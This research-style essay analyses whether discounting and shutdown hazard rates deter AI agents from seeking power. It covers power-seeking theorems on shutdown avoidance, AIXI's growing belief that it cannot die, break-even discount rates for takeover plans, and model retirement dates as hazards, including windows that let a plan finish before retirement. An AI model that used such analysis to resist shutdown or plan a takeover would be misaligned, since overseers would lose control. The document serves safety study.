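Psychologists often associate hyperbolic discounting with people who reverse their preferences, such as someone who plans to save for Christmas and then spends the money in the summer. An agent that does not know the hazard rate need not reverse its preferences. If k = 1 and the agent must choose between 10 in nine years and 15 in ten years, the weights are 1/10 and 1/11. The two offers are then worth 1 and about 1.36, so the agent prefers the 15.

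Nine years later, an agent that has updated its beliefs gives a one-year delay a weight of 10/11, so it values the 15 at about 13.6 and still prefers to wait. An agent that instead restarts the original curve from the new present gives the same delay a weight of 1/2, so it values the 15 at only 7.5 and takes the 10. Someone could profit from this second agent by charging it a small fee to swap its claim on the 10 for a claim on the 15, and a second fee nine years later to swap back. The agent might also want to rewrite its own preferences to prevent this.

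Once the updating agent has survived until t, it weights a reward at date T by S(T)/S(t). This divides the value of every option by the same number, S(t), so their order can't change and the agent is consistent. Halevy proves a more general result for agents that maximise expected utility and add up utility over time. If they update by Bayes' rule, they keep to their original plans exactly when their pure time preference is exponential or absent, whatever pattern the hazard follows.

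Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that economists use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean either that someone is more patient about a pair of distant rewards than about the same pair close at hand, or that she changes her mind about one pair as it approaches. Sozou's agent is hyperbolic only in the first sense. Dasgupta and Maskin add that the agent should become even more determined to keep its original choice as the date approaches. This is slightly overstated, since the ratio between the values of the two rewards stays constant. The agent's response to new offers does change. On its first day, it would take 10 immediately over 15 in a year, but after nine years it would wait for the 15.

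### A universal agent that expects to live forever

The falling estimate is right on average if the hazard rates of actual agents follow the prior. Most agents still running after nine years will then have low hazards, and the average hazard among all the survivors will be 0.1. The estimate is too low for an agent that faces a high hazard and has been lucky. If λ is 1 for every agent, only 0.7% last five years, but each survivor will estimate its hazard at 1/6.

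Martin and colleagues prove that the theoretical agent AIXI makes this mistake too. They call an environment safe if the agent has no chance of dying, whatever its history, and risky otherwise. They construct a safe counterpart to each risky environment by removing the chance of death and scaling up the other probabilities to add up to 1. If a risky environment gives two observations a probability of 0.45 each and death a probability of 0.1, its safe counterpart gives each observation 0.5.

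Their Theorem 9 shows that in a safe, computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to the correct value, zero, with probability 1.

Theorem 10 assumes that the true environment is risky and that the agent also considers its safe counterpart possible. The ratio of the agent's belief in the true environment to its belief in the safe one can never rise, because only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from its own death. The ratio falls each time the agent survives a step on which it could have died. In the example above, each such step multiplies the ratio by 0.9, so an agent that starts out favouring the true environment by 100 to 1 will favour the safe one by about 2 to 1 after 50 such steps.

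According to Theorem 11, if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero in a risky environment too, whatever actions it takes. The proof relies on AIXI's Solomonoff prior, which gives simpler environments more weight. Theorems 9 and 10 hold for a wider class of Bayesian agents, but Theorem 11 doesn't hold for all of them. Theorem 11 also concerns the limit of an endless run. At a constant hazard, nearly every agent dies long before then, so in practice the theorem describes the trend in long-lived agents' beliefs.

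Risks that the agent never takes are an exception. Suppose that one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. An AIXI that never jumps will see the same observations whether or not the cliff is deadly, so it has no reason to change its mind about the danger. It becomes certain that it will survive if it carries on as it is, but it may still think that jumping would kill it. It would become sure of its own immortality only by taking risks and surviving them. An agent whose owner might shut it down at any time takes such a risk just by operating, and its confidence grows each day that the owner leaves it running. Whether AIXI tries to avoid death at all depends on the sign of its rewards.

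All three theorems treat the shortfall in AIXI's probabilities as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is equally natural to treat the shortfall as total ignorance about what comes next. Their approach includes the standard way of valuing policies as a special case. On their reading, Theorem 11 would show that this ignorance runs out, not that the agent stops expecting to die.

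### Learning the rate from data

An agent that knows only about its own survival tends to underestimate a high hazard, but it can learn from the shutdowns of other agents. If it sees n shutdowns in a total of T years of operation, it should add n to α₀ and T to β₀. Suppose it starts with the exponential prior with mean 1 and then reads records of 99 shutdowns in 99 agent-years. It moves from the first row of the table to the fourth, where it rejects the ten-year plan. Surviving for ten years would then lower its estimate of the hazard only from 1 to 0.91. This update is valid only if the other agents faced the same hazard.

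In early experiments, researchers gave the agent a prior over hazard rates instead of having it learn the rate. In 2019, Fedus and colleagues built an agent that discounts hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discount curve is an average of exponential ones, so an action's value under hyperbolic discounting is the same average of its values under different discount factors γ. The agent therefore learned values for several γs at once and combined them in a weighted sum.

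The first experiment used a simple world where the agent makes one choice, between paths of different lengths. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end, so longer paths offer more reward but are riskier. The agent trained without any hazard. During testing, the hazard rate for each run came from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05 per step. The hyperbolic agent's estimates of the path values had a mean squared error of 0.002, while agents with a single γ had errors from 0.566 to 2.809.

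The hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on a good prior. Its error was 0.493 when it assumed twice the true mean hazard rate, and 0.814 when it assumed half, which is worse than the best single γ. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, its error was 0.235, barely better than the 0.266 of an agent with γ = 0.975. In the original test, an agent with this γ had also chosen the best path, though its estimates for the other paths were poor.

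Fedus and colleagues then added their method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari games, which improved its scores on 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned values for many γs and acted on only one did nearly as well. The gain apparently came from the extra learning task, with little contribution from hyperbolic choices. This is unsurprising, because the games contain little of the uncertain risk that hyperbolic discounting is meant for. Schultheis and colleagues note that the agent's policy doesn't change over time. The agent restarts the same discount curve at each step, so its preferences between the same future rewards can change as they get closer. This made no difference in the path-choosing task, because the agent chose only once.

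In *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*, Ali (2023) proposes to estimate an environment's hazard rate directly. His research plan uses standard tools of survival analysis, such as the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which can use data from runs that haven't ended yet. Once an agent has a good estimate, it can go back to exponential discounting with a single γ that matches the estimate. Ali also reports that in games with newly generated levels, learning over several horizons was not enough by itself, and the discount function the agent acted on affected its performance. This differs from the Atari result, possibly because an agent on an unfamiliar level is less sure of the risks.

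Other researchers have worked on parts of the problem. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) develops learning algorithms for tasks whose length is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to predict the hazard of a desired event, reaching the goal and staying there, at each future step from the agent's state, action and goal. A similar model could in principle learn to predict shutdown from records of past runs.

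In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designers set the hazard. Each action has a probability of continuing, α, which depends on how badly the action violates a constraint. The agent multiplies both its reward and its discount factor, γ, by α. If γ is 0.99, an action with α = 0.9 reduces the discount factor for that step to 0.891. The agent can therefore lengthen its horizon by obeying the constraint.

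Actual hazards can depend on behaviour in the same way, which makes them harder to learn. Fedus and colleagues suggest that the hazard may be a joint property of the environment and the agent's policy, since an agent can raise its hazard by going to dangerous places. If a company shuts down agents mainly for misbehaving, obedient agents will have a low hazard and the rest a high one. An average taken from the company's records would be wrong for both groups, and an agent that could tell the groups apart would know how to change its own hazard rate.

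## What do the theorems on power-seeking say about impatient agents?

The safety claim needs evidence that an agent with a high discount rate seeks less long-range power. Turner and colleagues come closest to testing this mathematically, with theorems that keep the discount factor γ as a variable. One result holds at every γ but covers few environments. Their most general result about avoiding shutdown concerns a perfectly patient agent.

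### How the theorems measure power

Turner and colleagues take a Markov decision process with finitely many states and leave its reward function blank. Each policy then produces a list of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted by γ. These lists are the agent's options, and a reward function determines which option is best. In symbols, the measure of power described earlier, which they write in capitals, is

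POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal agent's total discounted reward from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average reward per step, which keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1.

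Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with only one possible future then has a POWER of 0.5, the mean reward. If it can move to any of n states in one step and stay there, its POWER is n/(n + 1), the average value of the highest of n rewards. That is 0.67 for two states, 0.75 for three and 0.91 for ten.

The theorems also need a way of counting goals to say what agents "tend" to do. A draft from December 2020 drew each state's reward independently from the same distribution. The more general final version starts with any reward function and considers the family of functions made by reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such family, at least as many functions support it as contradict it.

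For example, an agent might have to choose between shutdown and two other states, all permanent, with rewards of 5, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of the six possible orders, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. However, "most" reward functions can mean barely more than half, and the count includes functions that no designer would choose.

### When patience changes the best action

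The agent in that example makes the same choice at every γ, because it can reach each state in one step and stay there. Patience only matters if the agent can face a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The December 2020 draft gives an exact condition for environments without chance events (Theorem 5.3). Let A and B be two states that the agent can move to next. Some reward function makes the best action depend on γ if and only if, for some such pair, B leads to a state C that A doesn't lead to, and one of these is also true:

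- The agent can't go straight to C.
- Once in A, the agent can neither stay there nor move to B.

Suppose A gives a reward of 0.8 per step for as long as the agent stays, while B gives no reward but leads to C, which gives 1 per step. Staying in A is worth 0.8/(1 − γ) and going through B to C is worth γ/(1 − γ), so the agent goes to C only if γ is above 0.8. If A gave 0.99 per step, γ would have to be above 0.99. For any agent, however patient, there is a reward function that would make a more patient agent act differently.

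Rankings by POWER can also depend on γ. In another example from the draft, one state offers a choice between two permanent states at the next step. A different state offers three, but only after a one-step wait. With uniform random rewards, the first has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. The second has

(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4,

which is larger only if γ is above 2/3. If the wait lasts ℓ steps, γ^ℓ replaces γ, and the threshold for γ rises to 0.96 for ten steps and 0.996 for a hundred.

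For a hazard-rate agent, γ^ℓ in this threshold is the probability of surviving the wait. Three options later give the agent more POWER than two options now if it has better than a two-thirds chance of lasting that long. At a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, that means a wait of up to about four years. Even with an unlimited number of later options, the agent needs a survival chance above one third, which allows a wait of 11 years. This limit applies because no reward in the example is larger than 1, and a very large reward would remove it.

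### How delay reduces POWER

The same reasoning applies to any position of power that the agent can only reach after a wait. If the agent has no choices for ℓ steps before it reaches state s_ℓ, Corollary 4.10 of the draft gives its present POWER as

POWER(s₀, γ) = (1 − γ^ℓ) × E[X] + γ^ℓ × POWER(s_ℓ, γ),

where E[X] is the mean reward. The table below assumes a mean reward of 0.5 and a POWER of 0.9 at the end of the wait.

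| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | POWER now, one step away | POWER now, ten steps away | POWER now, 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

At γ = 0.5, a strong position ten steps away is worth only 0.5004, compared with 0.5 for an agent that never gets a choice. At γ = 0.99, most of the advantage remains. A delay of ℓ steps multiplies the advantage by γ^ℓ, just as it would a single reward, so discounting has no special effect on power.

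The best formal support for the safety claim is that an agent gains little from seeking power if its effective horizon is much shorter than the time it takes to become powerful, at least if its rewards are bounded. But the formula assumes that the agent makes no choices while it waits. An agent that gathers power in stages, as someone building a business gains influence each year, may find each stage worthwhile by itself.

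### Results for greedy, impatient and patient agents

The theorems cover different ranges of γ, and those for the most patient agents require the weakest assumptions about the environment. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds results for agents that are almost completely greedy.

| Discount factor | Result | What the environment must be like |
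|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | A state with more immediate successors has more POWER | One state's next moves include a copy of the other's |
| Any γ from 0 to 1 | Keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions | One action's options include a step-by-step copy of the other's |
| Close to 1 | A state with more long-run options has more POWER | One state's long-run options include a copy of the other's, and more |
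| 1 (average reward) | Actions that lead to more long-run options, including avoiding shutdown, are optimal for most reward functions | Only the long-run options have to match |

The second row is Proposition 6.9 of the final paper. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down for good. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of two states or move between them. The left-hand room is the same except that the agent can't stay in one of the states. Anything the agent could do on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right, and staying shut down has a counterpart in both rooms. Whatever γ is, going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left, and going left is optimal for at least as many as shutting down.

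The counterparts have to match step by step, because an option that arrives one step later has different discounted visit counts. In the earlier example, the three states available after a wait didn't contain a copy of the two states available at once, so the proposition couldn't rank them. The proposition also requires that the agent have no other route to the states behind either action. It therefore applies to impatient agents mainly when gaining power takes no extra time. It could cover an agent that can accept a large budget as quickly as a small one, but not one that would have to spend five years building up the large budget.

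Even where the tendency applies, impatience can make it weak. In the draft's example, one action leads to a single fixed future and another leads to a choice between two. With uniform random rewards, the second action is optimal with probability (3 + γ)/6. This is 67% for the most patient agent, 58% at γ = 0.5, and 50% for a greedy one.

Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 concern agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run. Such an agent cares only about how often it visits each state in the long run, so it doesn't matter how long it takes to get there. The draft gives an example, based on a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which the agent can remain forever in any of 11 states, one of which represents shutdown. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best one to end in, so a sufficiently patient agent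 avoids shutdown for 10/11 of reward functions. If people will shut the agent down unless it stops them, it stops them for the same proportion of reward functions, "no matter how complex the preventative action."

An impatient agent is more sensitive to the complexity. Suppose that shutdown is one step away and that the ten other permanent states lie behind ℓ steps without choices. If rewards are uniform, the agent avoids shutdown with probability

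(1 − γ^ℓ) × 1/2 + γ^ℓ × 10/11.

With ten steps, this is 87% at γ = 0.99, 64% at γ = 0.9 and 50.04% at γ = 0.5. Impatience almost eliminates the tendency to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't create a tendency to accept it. The agent at γ = 0.5 mostly compares the reward for being off with the rewards for the next few steps. Random rewards make this a coin flip, but a typical task doesn't. Turner and colleagues mention agents rewarded for cleaning rooms or making coffee, which earn nothing once someone deactivates them. Such an agent may prefer to stay on just for the next cup. (Elliott Thornley has proved a separate theorem about how patience affects what an agent will pay to influence its own shutdown.)

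It is less clear what happens when γ is just below 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one state has strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also has more for every γ close enough to 1. The December 2020 draft made the same argument about which actions are likely to be optimal, assuming independent rewards. The final version allows a much wider range of reward functions, but it makes the argument only for POWER and leaves the claim about optimal actions to future work. γ may also have to be very close to 1. In the comparison between two options now and three later, the threshold is 0.9996 when the wait is 1,000 steps.

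### Which power an impatient agent seeks

The dissertation shows that when γ = 0, the POWER of a state depends only on the agent's next move. For example, one state might have five exits that all lead to the same dead end, while another has two exits, one of which leads to a hundred permanent states. With uniform rewards, the first state has a POWER of 0.83 at γ = 0, and the second has 0.67. As γ approaches 1, the first state's POWER falls to 0.5 and the second's rises to 0.99. The dissertation adds that the ranking of states by POWER stops changing once γ is close enough to 1.

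A completely greedy agent moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward and ignores the number of exits beyond, so it doesn't seek even this short-range POWER. If rewards are independent, a neighbour with five exits is no more likely to have the highest reward than a neighbour with one. The number of exits begins to influence an agent's choice as soon as γ is above zero.

The draft also shows that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by less than (1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 the difference is at most about 0.01, so a very patient agent has little reason to prefer one state to the other for the sake of its options. At γ = 0.5 the bound is 1, which is no constraint when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A patient agent seeking power therefore cares mostly about changes that are slow or impossible to reverse, while an impatient agent may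 care a lot about which state it is in now.

These results suggest that discounting affects what kind of power an agent seeks more than whether it seeks power. An agent with an effective horizon of a week would have little reason to spend years buying factories, but it might still want an administrator's password it could use that afternoon. How much safety discounting provides depends on how quickly the agent can gain dangerous amounts of power. A more capable agent may need only days for a plan that would take a weaker one years, so the same discount rate would restrain it less.

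### Do the theorems show that anyone is in danger?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorems show much less about catastrophe than people assume. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that money is useful for most of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

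His first complaint is that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not taking power from people. An agent can have a lot of POWER and use it to benefit humanity. To connect the two, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they make this conjecture only for γ close to 1. For an impatient agent, neither the theorems nor the conjecture supports the step from keeping options open to harming people.

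Thorstad pays little attention to time preference. He presents the results that hold at every γ below 1 and leaves the average-reward result, Corollary 6.14, to a footnote, because he thinks the extra mathematics wouldn't affect his argument. That is reasonable for his purposes, since he objects to what people infer from the theorems, not the theorems themselves. The difference does matter for the safety claim, because the results he presents need step-by-step copies and the one in the footnote doesn't.

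Thorstad also argues that designers could easily defeat the threat in the model. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move between any two states in one step, and each state might be a different way of counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. This works at every γ, so it would fool impatient agents as well as patient ones. Thorstad agrees that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are equally worthless, but he thinks this objection gives up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive to begin with.

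The word "most" has the same problem. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. The theorems show that if these values were shuffled among the states, the agent would usually do something else. But the agent has the original values, and Thorstad doubts that reasonable training could easily have produced the shuffled ones. He compares this to a person deciding whether to help or harm an old lady. There are many ways to harm her and few ways to help, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

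Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so an arbitrary one isn't the right model of what designers will produce. But they reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, since learned policies are rarely optimal and agents usually see only part of their environment. Turner later extended the theory to many decision procedures that aren't optimal, as long as changing some parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes. Thorstad answers that applying this to advanced trained agents is still speculation.

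The theorems shuffle the rewards but hold the discount factor γ fixed, as if designers could choose it exactly while knowing nothing about the agent's goals. Designers have less need of a high discount rate if Thorstad is right that training can reliably shape an agent's values. If he is wrong, training may not reliably set the discount rate either.

Thorstad's 2024 paper also criticises a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions and adds up utility without discounting. In the simplest version, every region consists of bits, and the agent can scramble a useful bit in one region to gain a unit of energy, then spend it at the next step to create a useful bit in another region. If a useful bit is worth w per step in the region where people live and v elsewhere, an undiscounted agent with a long future ahead of it scrambles the human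 region's bits whenever v is larger than w.

Discounting barely changes this. The loss begins one step before the gain, so the condition becomes γv > w. If v is 10 and w is 1, every agent with γ above 0.1 scrambles the bits. If w is 0, every agent with γ above 0 does. Thorstad replies that designers choose w and would presumably make it large. Taking the resources is quick in this model, so the agent's patience matters far less than how much it cares about the human region.

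None of this shows that impatient agents are safe. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish a danger, and a theorem that doesn't apply at low γ can't be used to prove safety there either.

### Power without a discount factor

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney defends part of the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. He objects that the existing theorems assume too much about an agent's goals, including that it maximises a discounted sum of rewards. His agents have no discount factor γ. They move through a decision tree of choices and chance events, and they care only about the final outcome. An agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes from the first point.

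Tarsney makes "wider" precise in several ways. In the simplest, the agent can bring about everything from the stronger position that it could from the weaker one, plus other outcomes. An agent with randomly chosen goals is then more likely than not to pick the stronger position. If the stronger position extends the range of possible outcomes in every direction, the agent will almost certainly pick it. Tarsney acknowledges that these results are elementary but thinks they are still informative, because they imply that agents will accept some loss or risk to gain power.

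Real choices rarely fit these definitions, since gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do, but he proves that no such ranking can cover every case. His counterexample works with three or more outcomes. With ten, the first position lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second position lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each.

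An agent that likes every outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. We can't tell which position is more powerful, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

Tarsney's framework has no discounting, but it can represent impatience by dating outcomes, so that gaining something this year and gaining it next year count as different outcomes. An impatient agent reliably prefers the earlier date, so its goals no longer count as random, and the results that depend on relabelling outcomes don't apply to it. The result about a range that extends in every direction still applies, since it requires only that the agent maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes. However, a delay usually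 prevents the range from extending in every direction, because an agent that spends a year gaining power can no longer bring about this year's outcomes. This matches Proposition 6.9, in which power attracts agents at any γ if gaining it takes no time.

A modelled hazard fits into the tree even more easily, as a chance event that may stop the agent before it gains power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.9 if it succeeds, 0.45 if it settles for what it can get now, and 0 if something stops it on the way. It will make the attempt if the chance of being stopped is below one half. At a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, it will therefore make only attempts that take less than about seven years, even though it has no time preference.

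Tarsney thinks his results are most useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would prefer this to a position with little influence, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or the attempt would require a very large sacrifice. If the agent is surrounded by powerful rivals, as even the most powerful people are today, such power may be out of reach and seeking it may be dangerous. A high discount rate adds the most protection in such a world, where taking control would be slow, and much less if one agent could take control within its effective horizon.

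## How high must the rate be to make seizing power not worth it?

The discount rate needed to make a particular plan to seize power not worth it depends on how much power the agent would gain, how long the plan would take and how likely it is to succeed. The theorems on power-seeking don't specify what rate designers should choose.

### The break-even rate

Suppose an agent can either do its ordinary work, which has a value of 1, or give it up for a plan to seize power. The plan takes time T and succeeds with probability p. Success pays R times as much as the ordinary work, and failure pays nothing. If the agent discounts at rate λ, the plan is worth taking when

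pRe^(−λT) > 1.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln(pR) > λT, so deterrence requires

λ > ln(pR)/T.

To avoid double counting, p must leave out any hazard that λ already covers. The condition is the same when both options produce steady streams of reward, because discounting then multiplies both by the same factor, 1/λ.

*Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally*, a forum post by EulersApprentice, gives an early estimate. The post describes an AI that wants paperclips and could start a world takeover with a ten-minute phone call but would have to wait half a year for the results. The Earth contains about 6 × 10²⁷ grams of matter. The post adds a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of working undisturbed and estimates the payoff at roughly 10³⁰, or about 2¹⁰⁰. The AI therefore won't bother with a takeover that would take more than 100 half-lives. EulersApprentice suggested a half-life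 as short as one second for prototypes, which developers could lengthen as they came to trust the AI.

The half-year scheme requires a less extreme rate. With p = 1, λ must exceed ln(10³⁰)/0.5, or about 138 a year, which gives an effective horizon of under three days. A reward one day away then keeps 69% of its weight, one a week away keeps 7%, and one a month away keeps 0.001%. Such an agent could still do same-day tasks like fixing a bug, but it would neglect almost anything that pays off a month later.

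| Payoff R | Length of plan | λ must exceed (per year) | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | Half a year | 138 | 2.6 days |
| 10³⁰ | One year | 69 | 5.3 days |
| 10 | One year | 2.3 | 159 days |
| 2 | One year | 0.69 | 1.4 years |

Errors in R and p matter little, because the formula uses their logarithm. If the AI would otherwise make a million paperclips, R falls to 10²⁴, but the threshold for the half-year plan only falls from 138 to 111. With the original R, a one-in-a-thousand chance of success lowers the threshold from 138 to 124. An error in T matters much more, since halving T doubles the threshold.

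The difference between the top and bottom of the table comes mostly from what the agent values. A payoff of 10³⁰ depends on the AI valuing the last paperclip as much as the first. A commenter on the post suggested a utility function that stops rising at ten paperclips. With that function, if the AI would make one paperclip without seizing power, R can't be larger than 10.

Diminishing returns also lower the rate needed. If the AI's utility is the number of zeros in its paperclip count, a million paperclips are worth 6 and 10³⁰ are worth 30. The ratio R is then only 5, and a rate of about 3.2 a year is enough to make the half-year plan not worth it.

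If utility has no upper limit, there may be no rate high enough. The same commenter imagined an AI that sees a one-in-a-million chance of creating an astronomical number of paperclips in a parallel universe.

### Hazards that AI systems actually face

One rate can satisfy both the correctness claim and the safety claim only if the true hazard exceeds these thresholds. Retirement is an obvious hazard for an AI model, and developers publish the dates. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 exactly 12 months after the date in its identifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months and Claude Haiku 3 after 25. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 in December 2026, 16 months after its version date, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o after 29 months. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* listed two Gemini 1.5 models with lifespans of exactly one year. If models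 last between 12 and 29 months on average, the hazard rate is between 0.4 and 1 a year.

The table compares these rates with two others. The Stern Review used a rate of 0.1% a year for human extinction. The rate for a single run of a model is much higher, because the run may end within an hour even if the company keeps the model for years.

| Hazard | λ (per year) | Deters a half-year plan if pR is below | Deters a certain payoff of 10³⁰ if it takes longer than |
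|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.001 | 1.0005 | 69,000 years |
| Retirement after 29 months on average | 0.41 | 1.2 | 167 years |
| Retirement after 12 months on average | 1 | 1.65 | 69 years |
| End of a run after one hour on average | 8,766 | About 10¹⁹⁰⁰ | 69 hours |

Retirement therefore deters only plans with a small expected gain. It also doesn't happen at a constant rate. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice and lists Claude Fable 5.2 for retirement no sooner than November 9, 2027. An agent running on that model in December 2026 could start a six-month plan with almost no risk of being retired before finishing it.

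Retirement is also a nullifying event only for some goals, and a successor might finish the plan. A retired model may also keep running. Anthropic has formally retired Claude Opus 3, for example, but still offers it to paying subscribers. An agent that seized power could prevent its own retirement, so this hazard might apply only until the plan succeeded.

The end of a run would deter an agent much more if it also ended the agent's plan. It does that only if the agent doesn't care what happens afterwards, or if no other run would continue its work. Agents that leave notes for later runs, or share a goal with them, face a much lower hazard.

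Human extinction is a nullifying event for goals that involve people. An AI that only wants paperclips may not need any people, and if its own takeover would kill them, its plan already includes their extinction. The rate is also too low to make seizing power not worth it, since even a 10% chance of extinction per decade is a hazard of only about 0.01 a year.

### Do agents have a half-life on long tasks?

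AI agents also tend to fail at long tasks, which could make an ambitious plan unattractive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's results on 170 tasks roughly fit a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time. An agent's half-life is then the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

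Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of tasks that were 59 minutes long. If the hazard rate is constant, it would complete a quarter of tasks twice that long, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. METR estimated this ratio at 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

Ord later changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's analysis based on the Weibull curve

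S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if k = 1 and falls during the task if k is smaller. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, so agents that get through the early part of a task seemed less likely to fail later.

Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this inference doesn't follow. If each task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others, the combined success curve looks as if the hazard falls, just as averaging over possible rates made the discount curve hyperbolic. Zhao also reanalysed METR's repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence of a falling hazard.

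A model may do worse on the early steps of a task when the task is longer. Zhao gave a model chains of arithmetic steps that were identical up to step 24. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

Other experiments count the agent's own steps instead of human minutes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of task. A constant failure rate per step fitted better than two alternative curves in 28 of 36 cases. Within long runs, however, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, which suggests a rising hazard.

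*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports an even faster decline for some models. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of short tasks, so a constant hazard predicts 28.6% for tasks twice as long, but it completed only 12.1%. Average success across all ten models in the study fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. It went from 76.3% to 59.8% and then 50.5% as task length doubled twice, compared with predictions of 58% and 34%. Averaging strong and weak models can itself flatten the curve, so these figures don't settle whether the hazard is constant.

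The shape of the curve greatly affects a long plan's chance of success. Suppose a takeover would take a skilled person 2,000 hours, about a working year, and the agent's half-life is 40 hours. With a constant hazard, the agent's chance of success is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and the same half-life, it is about one in 1,400.

The best agents now have a half-life of roughly 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that METR's latest figure was about a human working week and was doubling every 3.6 months. Another year at that pace would multiply the half-life by ten. The chance of finishing the 2,000-hour plan would then be about 3%, even with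 a constant hazard.

This kind of failure belongs in p, the plan's chance of success, and isn't a reason to care less about later rewards. It reflects mistakes made during the work, not how long the finished work keeps its value. An agent that discounted at its task-failure rate would undervalue a new water pipe just because the agent often fails at long programming tasks. It would also have to convert human working time to calendar time, which depends on how fast the agent works.

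Even a tiny probability of success, p, does little to deter an agent when the payoff is unbounded. One chance in 10¹⁵ of a payoff of 10³⁰ still has an expected value of 10¹⁵, so deterring a half-year plan with those odds would take a discount rate of about 69 per year. A bounded agent with R = 10 would reject the plan without any discounting.

### Free power, growing power and fast agents

The threshold formula assumes that the agent gives up all of its ordinary reward while it seeks power. Suppose it gives up only a fraction c of a steady reward of 1 a year until the plan is complete. Multiplying both sides by λ to compare the streams, the plan is worth taking when

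(1 − c)(1 − e^(−λT)) + pRe^(−λT) > 1.

If pR is greater than 1, deterrence therefore requires

λ > ln(1 + (pR − 1)/c)/T.

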